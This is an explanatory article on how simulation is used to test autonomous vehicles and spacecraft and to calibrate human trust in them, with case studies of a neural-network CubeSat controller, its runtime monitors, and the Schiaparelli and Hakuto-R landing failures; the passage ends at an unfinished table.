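# Simulation in the testing of autonomous robots and vehicles, and in setting how far people trust them

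## What simulation tests, and when in a system's life

Autonomous machines, such as driverless vans, satellites that hold their own orientation and robot arms that sort parts, carry out tasks without a person continuously at the controls. Engineers test them partly in the real world and partly in simulation, which means running the machine's software, and sometimes its hardware, against a computer model of its surroundings. Developers use simulation to choose a design and look for faults, regulators and military buyers use it to help judge whether a machine is safe enough to operate, and operators use it for training. Each group needs the model to resemble the world closely enough for its purpose, and much of the work is finding out whether it does.

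The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself along clear roads. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room, where a remote operator takes over and steers it through the single open lane. The vehicle resumes driving itself after the roadworks.

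It is hard to establish whether an autonomous delivery van is safe through road trials alone. A day of trials at real roadworks requires a crew and a closed lane, and the most important trials put a person in front of a moving van. Serious faults may also be rare. If a fault appears once in a million trips, a fleet making a thousand trips a day will take nearly three years, on average, to encounter it. The Department of Defense lists sun angle, rain, snow, road surface, vegetation, wildlife, pedestrians and other traffic among the conditions that can change how an autonomous system behaves, and puts the number of possible combinations in the range of billions to trillions.

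In an ordinary van, the driver handles most of this variety, slowing down for glare or ice without a written rule. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, points out that once machines take over such tasks, testers must look explicitly for the failures that people's training and common sense used to prevent. It adds that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of Australia's robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) list what a robot has to cope with on its own: its actions do not always have the same effect, its sensors show only part of the scene and make errors, and it lacks information about its surroundings and how they change.

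In testing, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires the van to stop within 40 metres of detecting a worker, the team measures whether it does. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in its intended setting. A van that stopped for every traffic cone could pass the 40-metre check and still fail validation, because remote operators would have to take over too often. Test and evaluation, or T&E, is the wider activity of running a system to collect evidence and judging from that evidence what it can do. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers mean the system to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. A scenario is a described sequence of events with parameters that testers can vary. For example, a worker might step out from behind a parked truck at different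 distances, walking speeds and times of day.

### Inside a simulator

*Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (Cortes, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Pentagon from the research organisation MITRE, uses the standard definitions. A model is an approximation of selected aspects of a real thing, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. A simulation is a way of running a model over time.

A simulator for the van needs models of the vehicle (its mass, tyres and brakes), its cameras and other sensors, the road and weather, and the other actors (drivers, cyclists and workers). It may run the van's real driving software or a simplified stand-in. The Department of Defense recommends the real software where practical, but warns that the vendor may own the code and buyers may have to negotiate access in the contract. Some models are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result.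 Others are stochastic. They draw some quantities at random, so the team has to run them many times to learn the spread of outcomes.

These parts work together in short time steps. The simulator computes where everything is and what the van's camera would record. The driving software receives that image and issues a command to steer or brake. The vehicle model computes where the command puts the van a fraction of a second later, the other actors respond to its new position, and the cycle repeats. This is called closed-loop simulation because the system's actions change the simulated world, which then changes what the system senses.

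Engineers can also test new software by replaying recorded data, such as camera footage from a real drive, and checking whether the software picks out the worker in each frame. The pictures are real, which is a considerable advantage for testing detection. But if the new software brakes half a second earlier than the van did on the day, the footage still shows the view from the van's original position, and a cyclist who swerved around the van still swerves, now for no reason. Replay therefore cannot show how one small mistake leads to the next. Closed-loop simulation can, but it needs a model of how the cyclist would have reacted, and that model may be wrong.

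### From pure software to the test track

Teams usually begin with everything simulated except the software, and then replace simulated parts with real ones.

Software-in-the-loop testing, the lowest level of testing, runs the real driving software on ordinary computers. Its great advantage is speed. A billion one-minute scenarios would take about 1,900 years to drive one after another, but a thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish them in about 17 hours. The Department of Defense says this kind of testing can examine trillions of scenarios, given enough computing power.

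Processor-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the computer that the van will carry. The simulation now runs in real time, so the test covers timing as well. If a decision that took 0.05 seconds in the data centre takes 0.3 seconds on board, a van at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels nearly four metres further before it starts to brake.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real sensors or actuators, such as the van's brake controller on a laboratory bench. The simulator supplies the signals that the part would receive on the road. This is the first stage at which the tests include noise, electrical faults and sluggish valves. Cortes and colleagues describe how testers can combine such components with simulations and complete real systems in a shared synthetic environment.

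In human-in-the-loop simulation a real person operates, supervises or meets the simulated system. For the van this would be a remote operator at a console, receiving a call from a vehicle that exists only in the computer. The team learns whether she grasps the situation in time, and whether her confidence in the van fits its performance. It should also test what the van does when she fails to answer. (Engineers use "human in the loop" in a second sense too, for a machine that must wait for a person to approve its decisions.)

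Live, virtual and constructive testing, or LVC, mixes all of these. "Live" refers to real equipment, "virtual" to real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" to simulated people operating simulated equipment. The real van might drive on an empty track while its software receives signals representing a car that a volunteer is driving in a simulator, along with a crowd of computer-generated pedestrians. This tests the van on a real surface without the risk of hitting a pedestrian. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. Connecting these elements is hard. Even Unity and Unreal Engine, both game engines used to simulate worlds, handle rotation in space differently, so engineers have to reconcile them before objects face the right way in both.

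After LVC testing, a system goes through fully live trials on a closed track, then operational tests with the intended users in realistic conditions. Teams can make the move to live trials more gradual by first putting the software into a cheaper or better-understood real vehicle. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests going from a simulated physics model to a small uncrewed aircraft, then to a stand-in fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the intended aircraft.

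No single kind of test replaces the others. Tests can cover huge numbers of conditions only if they are simplified, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department of Defense therefore recommends a cycle that starts with single components, such as a camera and its detection software. Testers run large batches of simplified simulations to find the conditions where the component works, where it fails and where the outcome is uncertain. They then run the more accurate tests on the uncertain conditions, because a test with a predictable result reveals little. If the results contradict those of the batch, the cause is usually an assumption or model in the simplified simulation. The team fixes it, reruns the batch and moves on to a larger part of the system.

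A low-fidelity simulation that models ice incorrectly may make icy roads look easy to pass, so testers never run the more accurate tests there that would expose the error. Reserving some track time for conditions that look safe in the batch results is a sensible precaution.

### Fidelity, validity and credibility

Fidelity is how much of the world's detail a simulator reproduces. It is tempting to treat this as a measure of quality, but a simple braking calculation shows why that fails. The distance *d* in which the van stops is roughly

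*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite, *μ* the grip between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula treats the van as a single point with no wheels, suspension or cargo. Take a speed of 15 metres per second, a delay of half a second and a grip of 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt. The answer is about 24 metres. For a team that wants to know whether the van can stop within 40 metres on a dry road, this crude model is good enough, since a moderate error would not change the answer.

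A far more detailed simulator might include photographic scenery, falling snow and every spring in the suspension, but still have its grip set at 0.7. The van would again stop in about 24 metres. On packed snow, with a grip nearer 0.2, the same van would need about 65 metres. The detailed simulator misleads because its grip value is wrong for snow, and its realistic appearance makes the mistake harder to suspect. For checking whether the camera can pick out a worker through falling snow, however, the scenery might be just what the team needs, and the formula would be useless.

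Validating a simulator means checking that it matches the world well enough for a stated use. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of results as well as their average. A simulator might match the average stopping distance of 24 metres measured on the track and still miss the occasional 35-metre stop, when a collision is most likely.

Credibility is how far people may rely on a simulator's results for a stated purpose, given the evidence about it. Even an accurate simulator can have low credibility if nobody has checked its accuracy. US defence policy requires that models used for official decisions be verified and validated throughout their lives, then accredited, which means formally accepted for one specific intended use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers this process. Civilian vehicle regulators must also decide whether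 to accept a simulator for a particular use when a manufacturer offers them simulated tests.

Even careful validation leaves some difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap or reality gap. Devitt and colleagues note that this gap can also matter after testing, because advanced robots simulate the effects of possible actions on board before choosing one. They raise the possibility of mixing simulators of different fidelity to reduce the computation needed, though engineers would then have to work out where each simulator is adequate.

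### Uses across the life cycle

The Department of Defense matches types of models and simulations to six uses, from requirements analysis to LVC testing. It also discusses training and testing after acceptance. These uses apply to the van as follows.

| Use of simulation | What the team wants to learn about the van |
|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | How good the driving software must be for the service to be worth running |
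| Design and formal analysis | The highest speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see |
| Simulation-based testing | Which mixtures of weather, traffic and road layout make it fail |
| Bench testing | Whether its own computer reaches decisions in time |
| Human-in-the-loop testing | Whether a remote operator can take over smoothly |
| LVC testing | How the real van handles encounters too dangerous to stage |
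| Training | Whether operators know its strengths and weaknesses before they meet it |
| After acceptance | Whether a software update has broken something that used to work |

Requirements analysis takes place before the driving software exists. Analysts add an imaginary version of it to a model of the delivery service and vary its abilities to see which ones matter. Formal analysis uses mathematics to find the limits of what a design can do. Solving the braking formula for speed is a simple example. A van that can see 40 metres ahead must stay below about 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, and below 12 on packed snow.

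Operators usually don't start training on a system until around the time of operational testing. The Department of Defense wants training to begin much earlier, in the same simulations that developers and testers use. Experienced operators could then help train the system's machine-learning parts while becoming familiar with the system. The Department expects this to give operators an appropriate level of trust in it, but cites no experiment showing that it does.

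After a system is accepted, simulation helps testers keep up with changes to it. Devitt and colleagues argue that frequent software updates make slow, one-off certification impractical. For autonomous weapons, US policy already requires testing after later changes to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. Repeating old tests on new software is called regression testing. Reports from the field also help correct the simulator, and this exchange continues throughout the system's life. Cortes and colleagues stress that test data should improve the models and simulation results should guide test planning.

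### Limits, and the question of trust

Building a good simulator requires a large upfront investment, and the data it needs may not exist. The Department of Defense also notes that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so running it faster makes the simulation less realistic. This weakens the main attraction of pure software testing, which is speed. If the van's software cannot run faster than real time, the billion scenarios that took a thousand computers 17 hours would take them almost two years.

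The Department also warns that relying too heavily on simulated results can lead to surprises in real use. A large number of runs makes it easy to trust the results too much. More runs reduce random error, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, but they don't reduce the error caused by a wrong value for the grip of snow. The Department prefers simulators owned by the government to those owned by the developer, and this independence helps to some extent. A company that builds both the van and its simulator may make the same mistake in each, such as assuming that every road worker wears an orange vest.

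Testers can also find faults without running anything. In a 2023 case reported by the Department of Defense, experts examined the control arrangements of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine. Their work led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, should include this kind of evidence alongside simulation and live trials. Runtime assurance is a monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe commands while the system operates. Where a team has validated the monitor, the Department accepts weaker evidence about the monitored software.

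All this evidence concerns the machine's trustworthiness. Trust is a state of the person using the machine, and it varies with experience, training and personality. In missile defence, where there may be only moments to respond, operators may trust a system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. A remote operator with calibrated trust leaves the van alone on roads it handles well and watches it closely on roads it does not.

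Simulation can help people decide how far to trust a machine only if its predictions hold in the real world. Whether the machine is a satellite, a lunar lander or a robotaxi in a fleet, testers need to compare what the simulation predicted with what the machine did, and judge how far that comparison justifies relying on the simulation for conditions nobody has tried.

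## A neural-network satellite controller, from textbook simulation to orbit

Operators rarely put an experimental controller in charge of a satellite just to see how it performs. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) explains that tests in orbit are expensive and that a mistake could cause a collision whose debris causes further collisions, while ground laboratories cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "trust gap", in which AI controllers have had too little testing for operators to trust them enough to allow more.

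The 2026 paper comes mainly from the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space. It describes how a team took one neural network from a textbook simulation to controlling a small satellite in orbit, and concludes that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in flight.

The job was fairly safe, which helped. The network turned the satellite but did not control its path. A bad turn can point the solar panels away from the Sun or the antenna away from the ground station, but operators can usually manage that. Turning is also easier to learn because it involves only three axes of rotation, and controlling the path as well would add three directions of motion.

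### The task

The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox, in a low circular orbit. The network had to keep a sensor on the satellite's body pointing within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun, while using little control effort. The engineers defined the target direction in a frame of reference that travels around the Earth with the satellite. In that frame, the Sun moves by up to about 4 degrees a minute.

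These requirements sometimes conflict. Let *θ* be the angle between the target and the Sun. If the sensor points as far from the Sun as the target requirement allows, it is *θ* + 30 degrees from the Sun. Both requirements can therefore hold only if

*θ* + 30° ≥ 45°, or *θ* ≥ 15°.

When the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target, no controller can point the satellite at the target and still keep it aimed far enough from the Sun, so the satellite has to turn away and come back to the target later.

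The team trained the network by reinforcement learning. In simulated runs the network tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network produced waypoints, which are orientations for the satellite to turn to. The satellite's ordinary attitude control system then carried out each turn with reaction wheels. (Speeding up a wheel inside the satellite turns the satellite the other way.)

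A network like this is usually small and does not change after training, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues say that existing methods for proving safety mathematically handle only small problems over short periods, which leaves testing as the main source of evidence.

### What each ground test added

The team trained the network in a first-principles model, built from textbook equations of motion. Training a controller by reinforcement learning takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the model has to be fast. They then used the same model to stress-test the controller, trying combinations of conditions and running an automated search for cases where it fails. They ran thousands of tests in this model before the flight.

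The next stage used Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator, with a medium-fidelity model of the satellite that would fly. Ten processor-in-the-loop tests followed, with the network running on the spacecraft processor and the Basilisk model on a separate computer.

These ten tests exposed two faults. The network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle after one turn before the next began, so the team reduced the command rate. They also corrected an error in the calculation of the waypoints.

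Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why thousands of earlier runs missed these faults. The Basilisk model was already in use before the processor tests, so the most likely explanation is what those tests added: the flight computer, its software environment and the messages between the two machines. More runs of the first-principles model might never have found a fault in the connection between the machines.

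Testers could see the problem with the command rate only in a closed-loop test, in which a simulated satellite had to follow the controller's commands. Traditional processor tests often check only that the software runs and how quickly. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), for instance, reports that every neural controller tested on a set of processors chose its action in well under a second. Such tests don't show whether a processor that calculates each waypoint promptly will send the next one too soon.

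Other developers deal with timing during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025), a team added random delays to its training simulator, then ran tens of tests with the onboard computer and attitude control hardware of the ArgoMoon satellite. The team credits the delays with helping its networks work with the real equipment.

For the eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, the CubeSat team added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which drives the reaction wheels, so commands passed through real control electronics before the simulator calculated the satellite's motion. The team did not inject faults, such as a failing sensor or wheel. They also did not measure the force that the actuators produced, so the tests could have missed a wheel that spun normally but turned the satellite too weakly.

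So few tests can find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. A fault that shows up in one test in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden through ten tests, and one that shows up in one test in a hundred has about a 90 per cent chance. The thousands of first-principles runs could have caught rarer problems, but only those the textbook equations could produce.

The team skipped one stage that the paper recommends for other systems, in which robot arms or drones imitate a spacecraft's motion in a laboratory. That stage is mainly useful for introducing real-world noise and testing cameras and other sensors, but the network's task involved no perception.

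### How well the simulations matched the flight

In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed near the target until the Sun approached, then turned the satellite away and kept the Sun outside the 45-degree limit. Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with the first-principles simulation, the processor tests and the hardware tests. The differences in attitude mostly stayed below 5 degrees and were largest while the satellite settled after big turns. The simulated rotation rates also largely matched the flight, apart from small differences in noise and settling.

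An error of 5 degrees is acceptable for checking whether a sensor stays within 30 degrees of a target, though it would be far too large for a space telescope. Even on this mission, if a simulation shows the sensor clearing the Sun zone by 3 degrees, a 5-degree error could put it inside. The network's design included an extra safety buffer around the zone for this sort of reason.

A more serious weakness in the claim of prediction is that the team made the comparison plots after the flight, starting each simulation from the satellite's actual initial conditions. This method, which weather forecasters call a hindcast, tests whether the model gets the motion right from a known starting point. Forecasting the flight in advance is harder because the starting point is uncertain. For example, if the Sun approached the target almost head-on, a small difference in the starting attitude could send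 the satellite around the other side of the Sun.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can know the starting state precisely enough days or weeks ahead, and says that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the expected bounds on performance. That is reasonable, but the paper publishes no bounds set before the flight. The team could have simulated hundreds of plausible starting states, published the range of results and then checked whether the flight fell inside it. Without such a check, the evidence supports the model of the satellite's motion better than the claim of prediction.

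A hindcast, or simulation of a past event, can still fail, as a German experiment shows. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that the University of Würzburg trained entirely in simulation and then ran on InnoCube, a 3U CubeSat. The network first turned the satellite to a commanded attitude on 30 October 2025. In December the team had it make seven turns in a row, then simulated those turns using the starting attitude and rotation recorded in flight.

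| Measure for the seven turns | Simulation | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to settle within 1 degree of the target | 14–38 seconds | 44–96 seconds |
| Average settling time | 34 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Pointing error after settling | Below 1 degree | Below 1 degree |

The simulation accurately predicted how precisely the satellite would point, but was wrong by almost a factor of two about how long it would take. In a separate set of six different turns, the simulated satellite settled faster than the real one in five and slower in one. The real reaction wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and could also stop responding at low speeds. The simulation included neither problem. After seeing the flight data, the team chose not to correct the simulation, because it wanted to test whether the network could cope with conditions absent from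 its training. The network coped with them but took longer.

This makes the agreement in the American flight more impressive, since knowing the starting point did not guarantee a match. But the two results are hard to compare. The Würzburg network sent commands straight to the wheels, so their faults affected it immediately. In the American flight, the ordinary attitude control system commanded the wheels and may have hidden some of their peculiarities. Würzburg also measured settling to within 1 degree, a standard that a model with errors of up to 5 degrees could easily fail.

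The American network did not have to recognise anything in an image, so its flight did not test whether a simulated camera would mislead a controller. The paper also reports no jammed wheel or close approach by another spacecraft, so the evidence covers only ordinary operation. These limits narrow the result without weakening it, because a claim about ordinary turns by this satellite can be sound even if nobody knows what would happen with a broken wheel.

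However, simulation and flight agree more easily when the flight is uneventful. The first-principles model also matched the flight closely, which suggests that this task didn't require a detailed simulator. This agreement doesn't show that the same series of tests would predict a docking, where contact between two spacecraft matters and small errors can damage both.

The paper's stronger evidence is about finding faults. Ten processor tests found two problems that the team fixed before the flight, a result that does not depend on how the data were later plotted. Hobbs and colleagues now recommend rapid work in the first-principles model, processor tests aimed at timing and connections, and hardware tests only for risky situations or final designs. This advice fits their experience. They name no fault that the hardware tests exposed, but they ran only eight, with no injected failures, so it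 would be unwise to conclude that hardware tests are unnecessary.

### A monitor trained on simulated data

Ground tests cannot cover every situation, so the team also developed a monitor called BetterNet to estimate during flight whether the network was about to perform badly.

Each layer of a neural network produces a set of intermediate numbers as it processes inputs. The team recorded these numbers in medium-fidelity simulations, along with whether the satellite met its pointing and Sun requirements, then fitted a statistical model linking the numbers to the outcomes. In flight, the monitor uses the network's intermediate numbers to estimate the probability that the satellite will meet both requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the numbers differ from those in the simulations.

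On the flight data, a monitor that had learned only from simulation gave nearly six minutes' warning. The satellite performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, though it still kept the sensor far enough from the Sun.

The satellite missed its target because it was avoiding the Sun, whose motion is predictable. In 350 seconds the Sun can move about 23 degrees relative to the target. Given the orbit and the Sun's position, a short program could have calculated when the requirements would conflict, which makes the warning less remarkable. Hobbs and colleagues do not compare BetterNet with such a program, so it is unclear what the monitor adds in this case. The monitor would be more useful where nobody can specify the cause of failure in advance.

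They also don't say how low the prediction must fall before the monitor raises an alarm. A low threshold could make the warning much shorter than 350 seconds, while a high one might cause many false alarms, and a single flight is not enough to measure how often they would occur. Operators may begin to ignore alarms that are frequently false. The 2022 paper cites research in which pilots responded to such alarms by switching off critical warning systems.

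The outlier score stayed low throughout the period shown, meaning the flight resembled the simulations. This is good evidence that the simulations covered the right conditions. However, the flight did not test whether the score rises in unfamiliar conditions, which is its main purpose.

A monitor fitted on simulated data can also be wrong where the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulated wheels always respond to commands but the real ones sometimes don't. When a real wheel stops responding, the satellite's attitude and rotation may still look normal at that moment, so the network's intermediate numbers would look normal too. The monitor would predict success, because those numbers led to success in simulation. Fitting it on some hardware tests with deliberate faults might help, but the team's hardware tests did not yet include any.

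### Runtime assurance

BetterNet only estimates how well the network will perform. Runtime assurance blocks or replaces the network's unsafe commands. Engineers can verify its comparatively simple monitor and backup without proving that the network always behaves well. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (2016) proposed this approach for a similar satellite a decade before the American flight.

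Some monitors compare the satellite's current state with fixed limits, while others simulate a short way ahead to check whether the satellite will break one. When a command fails the check, the system may switch to a backup controller. The backup might put the satellite into a safe mode, with its panels facing the Sun, or be a simpler controller that can finish the mission.

Switching can interrupt a test that needed only a small correction. A filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the network wanted. Take a simplified satellite whose controller directly sets how fast it turns, and let *h* be the number of degrees by which the sensor clears the 45-degree Sun limit. The filter can require

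d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a constant that the engineers choose. If *α* is 0.1 per second and the sensor clears the limit by 10 degrees, it may move towards the Sun at no more than 1 degree per second. At 2 degrees of clearance the maximum is 0.2 degrees per second, and at the limit itself the sensor may not move any closer. Among the turns that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the network's command. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

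A filter can enforce several conditions at once. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) models a 6U CubeSat with an antenna, a sensor and a solar panel on different faces, where a turn that helps one may hinder another. But the filter needs access to the right commands, and the American network produced waypoints. At that level, a guardrail can only alter the requested waypoint or switch controllers. Hobbs and colleagues say such guardrails tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce torque limits.

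The paper leaves the results for its guardrails to future work. Its broader argument is therefore incomplete, because it relies on guardrails to make up for what ground tests miss. The omission does not weaken the comparison between simulation and flight, which concerns the network's behaviour.

In what appears to be the same flight, the monitor and guardrails ran in "shadow mode", according to a press release from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026). Their responses were logged so that engineers could see them, but did not take effect. If it is the same flight, the network avoided the Sun without their help, which is a point in its favour. But the flight could not show whether an intervention would have worked, because changing a command would have changed how the satellite moved and therefore what inputs the network received next.

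The Würzburg team's safety system could shut off the network if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The satellite would then drift without control, which was safe because its solar panels could still supply enough power while it tumbled. Djebko and colleagues report that the system never had to intervene in any experiment. This is a good sign for the network, but it means the shutdown was not tested by a real emergency in orbit.

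Engineers could test a pointing guardrail without waiting for an emergency. The 2022 paper describes a safer way to test spacecraft that fly close together, in which two satellites stay 50 kilometres apart in orbit while their software behaves as though they were 1 kilometre apart. Similarly, engineers could define a forbidden zone around an empty patch of sky, command the satellite to point into it, and see whether the guardrail turns it away.

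## Two crashed landers and what their simulations left out

The CubeSat flew much as its simulations had predicted, but its job left more room for error than a landing, which allows only one attempt. Two landers crashed despite extensive simulation. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016, and the Tokyo company ispace lost Hakuto-R Mission 1 on the Moon in April 2023. Most of their equipment worked, but in each case the software calculated the wrong altitude, and the engines stopped while the lander was still kilometres above the ground.

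### Schiaparelli's last two minutes

ESA built the 577-kilogram Schiaparelli to rehearse a Mars landing before sending a rover. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the inquiry ESA ordered after the crash, and is the source for the times below. The altitudes for the parachute and heat shield come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, published a month after the crash.

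| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at about 12 km |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away at 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts to use the radar, although its readings have failed a consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
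| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

Schiaparelli kept track of its attitude, or orientation, with an inertial measurement unit, which contains gyroscopes and accelerometers. The software added up the measured rotation from moment to moment to work out which way the lander was pointing. It needed this attitude to turn a radar distance into an altitude. In simplified form,

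*h* = *r* cos *θ*

where *h* is the altitude, *r* the distance that the radar measures and *θ* the angle between the radar beam and the vertical.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the lander swinging about 2.5 times a second. For a moment the lander rotated faster than the inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a "saturation flag". While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted far longer. By the time it cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

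Most of the error came from how long the flag lasted. If we take the limit as roughly 150 degrees per second, the software would calculate only about 2 degrees of rotation in 15 milliseconds and would need just over a second to reach 165 degrees.

The error had no effect until the radar switched on. With *θ* at 165 degrees, a radar distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of about −3.9 km. The software detected that the radar and inertial data disagreed, but after more than five seconds it used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible. The radar was working properly, but the designers had treated the attitude as certain and had included no check to reject a negative altitude. The software therefore released the parachute, ran the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off, because it calculated that the lander was already on the ground.

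### Why the Mars simulations missed it

The project could check the whole descent before the flight only with an end-to-end simulator, which combined models of the atmosphere, the vehicle, its parachute, its sensors and its thrusters. Engineers ran it repeatedly with randomly drawn values, a method called Monte Carlo analysis, and set their safety margins from the spread of results.

Tolker-Nielsen reports that the parachute model predicted too mild a deployment. It assumed that the lander's orientation when it fired the parachute out determined the parachute's position when inflation began. It also left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur when a parachute opens at supersonic speed. The inquiry concluded that these changes alone could explain the violent rotation. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated the deployment with its own more detailed model,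 and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs.

JPL's engineers knew by then what had happened, which makes a fault easier to find. But NASA already had wind-tunnel results and flight experience that supported the same conclusion, and its engineers had published a paper on their parachute models in 2013. The inquiry judged that the project should have expected rotation beyond the sensor's limit.

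Even with the mild model, the lander rotated faster than 150 degrees per second in one case in the Monte Carlo runs before the flight. The engineers thought they had enough margin above this figure and did not look for combinations of conditions that would make the rotation worse. Because they expected no saturation, they did not plan for it.

To expose the fault, a simulation run needed both a rotation above the limit and a flag lasting about a second, so a better parachute model would probably not have been enough by itself. The main contractor had written the simulator's model of the inertial unit, and the unit's supplier had not formally validated it. If the simulated flag cleared after the assumed 15 milliseconds, the simulated lander would have coped with the swing, as the inquiry thinks the real one probably would have.

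Including that run required knowing how long the flag lasted, which nobody had measured. Engineers could have measured it directly by turning the unit faster than its limit on a bench and timing the flag. Even without a measurement, an engineer who knew only that it was missing could have varied the duration in simulation from a few milliseconds to a few seconds. Expertise in parachutes was not essential either. For the next mission, the inquiry recommended stress tests with a very simple model, in which the parachute line pulls on the lander with a force that varies in strength and direction.

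Hardware-in-the-loop tests could have caught the problem, but the project's test bench could not feed simulated motion to the inertial unit. Engineers used the unit there only to check its wiring and the signs of its signals. The inquiry also found a sign error in how the flight software handled saturation. The design model contained the same error, so the code matched the model. Later tests showed that this error had not contributed to the crash.

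According to the inquiry, if the flag had really lasted 15 milliseconds, the other root causes would probably never have been found. Schiaparelli would have landed, and its success would have seemed to confirm a parachute model that was badly wrong.

### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) gives the company's account of its first landing attempt. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. It estimated its altitude from an inertial unit and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports that the two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped away and the measured altitude jumped by about 3 km.

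The rangefinder was right. But the software contained a filter that treated a large gap between measured and estimated altitude as a sign of a broken sensor. A basic filter of this type accepts a reading only if

|*h*ₘ − *h*ₑ| ≤ *g*

where *h*ₘ is the measured altitude, *h*ₑ the estimated altitude and *g* the largest gap that the designers allow. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that *g* is 1 km and the estimate is 6 km when the rangefinder measures 9 km. The filter rejects the reading, so nothing corrects the estimate. The gap remains, and the filter rejects the next reading too. Such a filter protects the lander from a bad sensor, but it also locks in a bad estimate unless the designers provide a way out.

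At about 01:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its software estimated its altitude as zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. At 1 metre per second, the rest of the descent would have taken another 83 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel and fell. A 5 km fall in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second, which is consistent with SpaceNews's report of more than 100 metres per second. The rim accounts for about 3 km of the altitude error. The rest may have come from drift in the inertial estimate, which the software could no longer correct.

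ispace had not designed the mission for Atlas. When it completed its critical design review in February 2021, it planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It later chose Atlas to get more value from the mission for itself and its paying customers. Quartz reports the chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, as saying that the company made the change months before the launch in December 2022, while Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, puts it only one month before. ispace publicly named Atlas as its main site in November 2022, with Lacus Somniorum among the alternatives, so Mehta's date may be that of the announcement.

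The accounts of the simulations also differ slightly. Mehta describes extensive tests for Lacus Somniorum in a simulator that used real terrain data. Quartz reports that the simulations did not account for the topography of Atlas, and ispace concedes that they did not adequately cover the terrain along the lander's route.

Simulating the actual flight software along the planned route to Atlas, over a map of the real terrain, would have exposed this fault. To propose that test, someone needed to know only that the route crossed a 3 km cliff. Someone who also knew about the filter could have predicted the result without a computer. Different people may have known these two facts, since the American company Draper wrote the landing software while ispace chose the site. ispace accepted the blame and traced the fault to requirements it had set for Draper.

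### Three ways to miss a fault

The two crashes include three ways a simulation campaign can miss a fault. A model can be wrong, the model can be right but the runs cover too narrow a range, or a later change can make the test obsolete.

| Why the campaign missed the fault | Example | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
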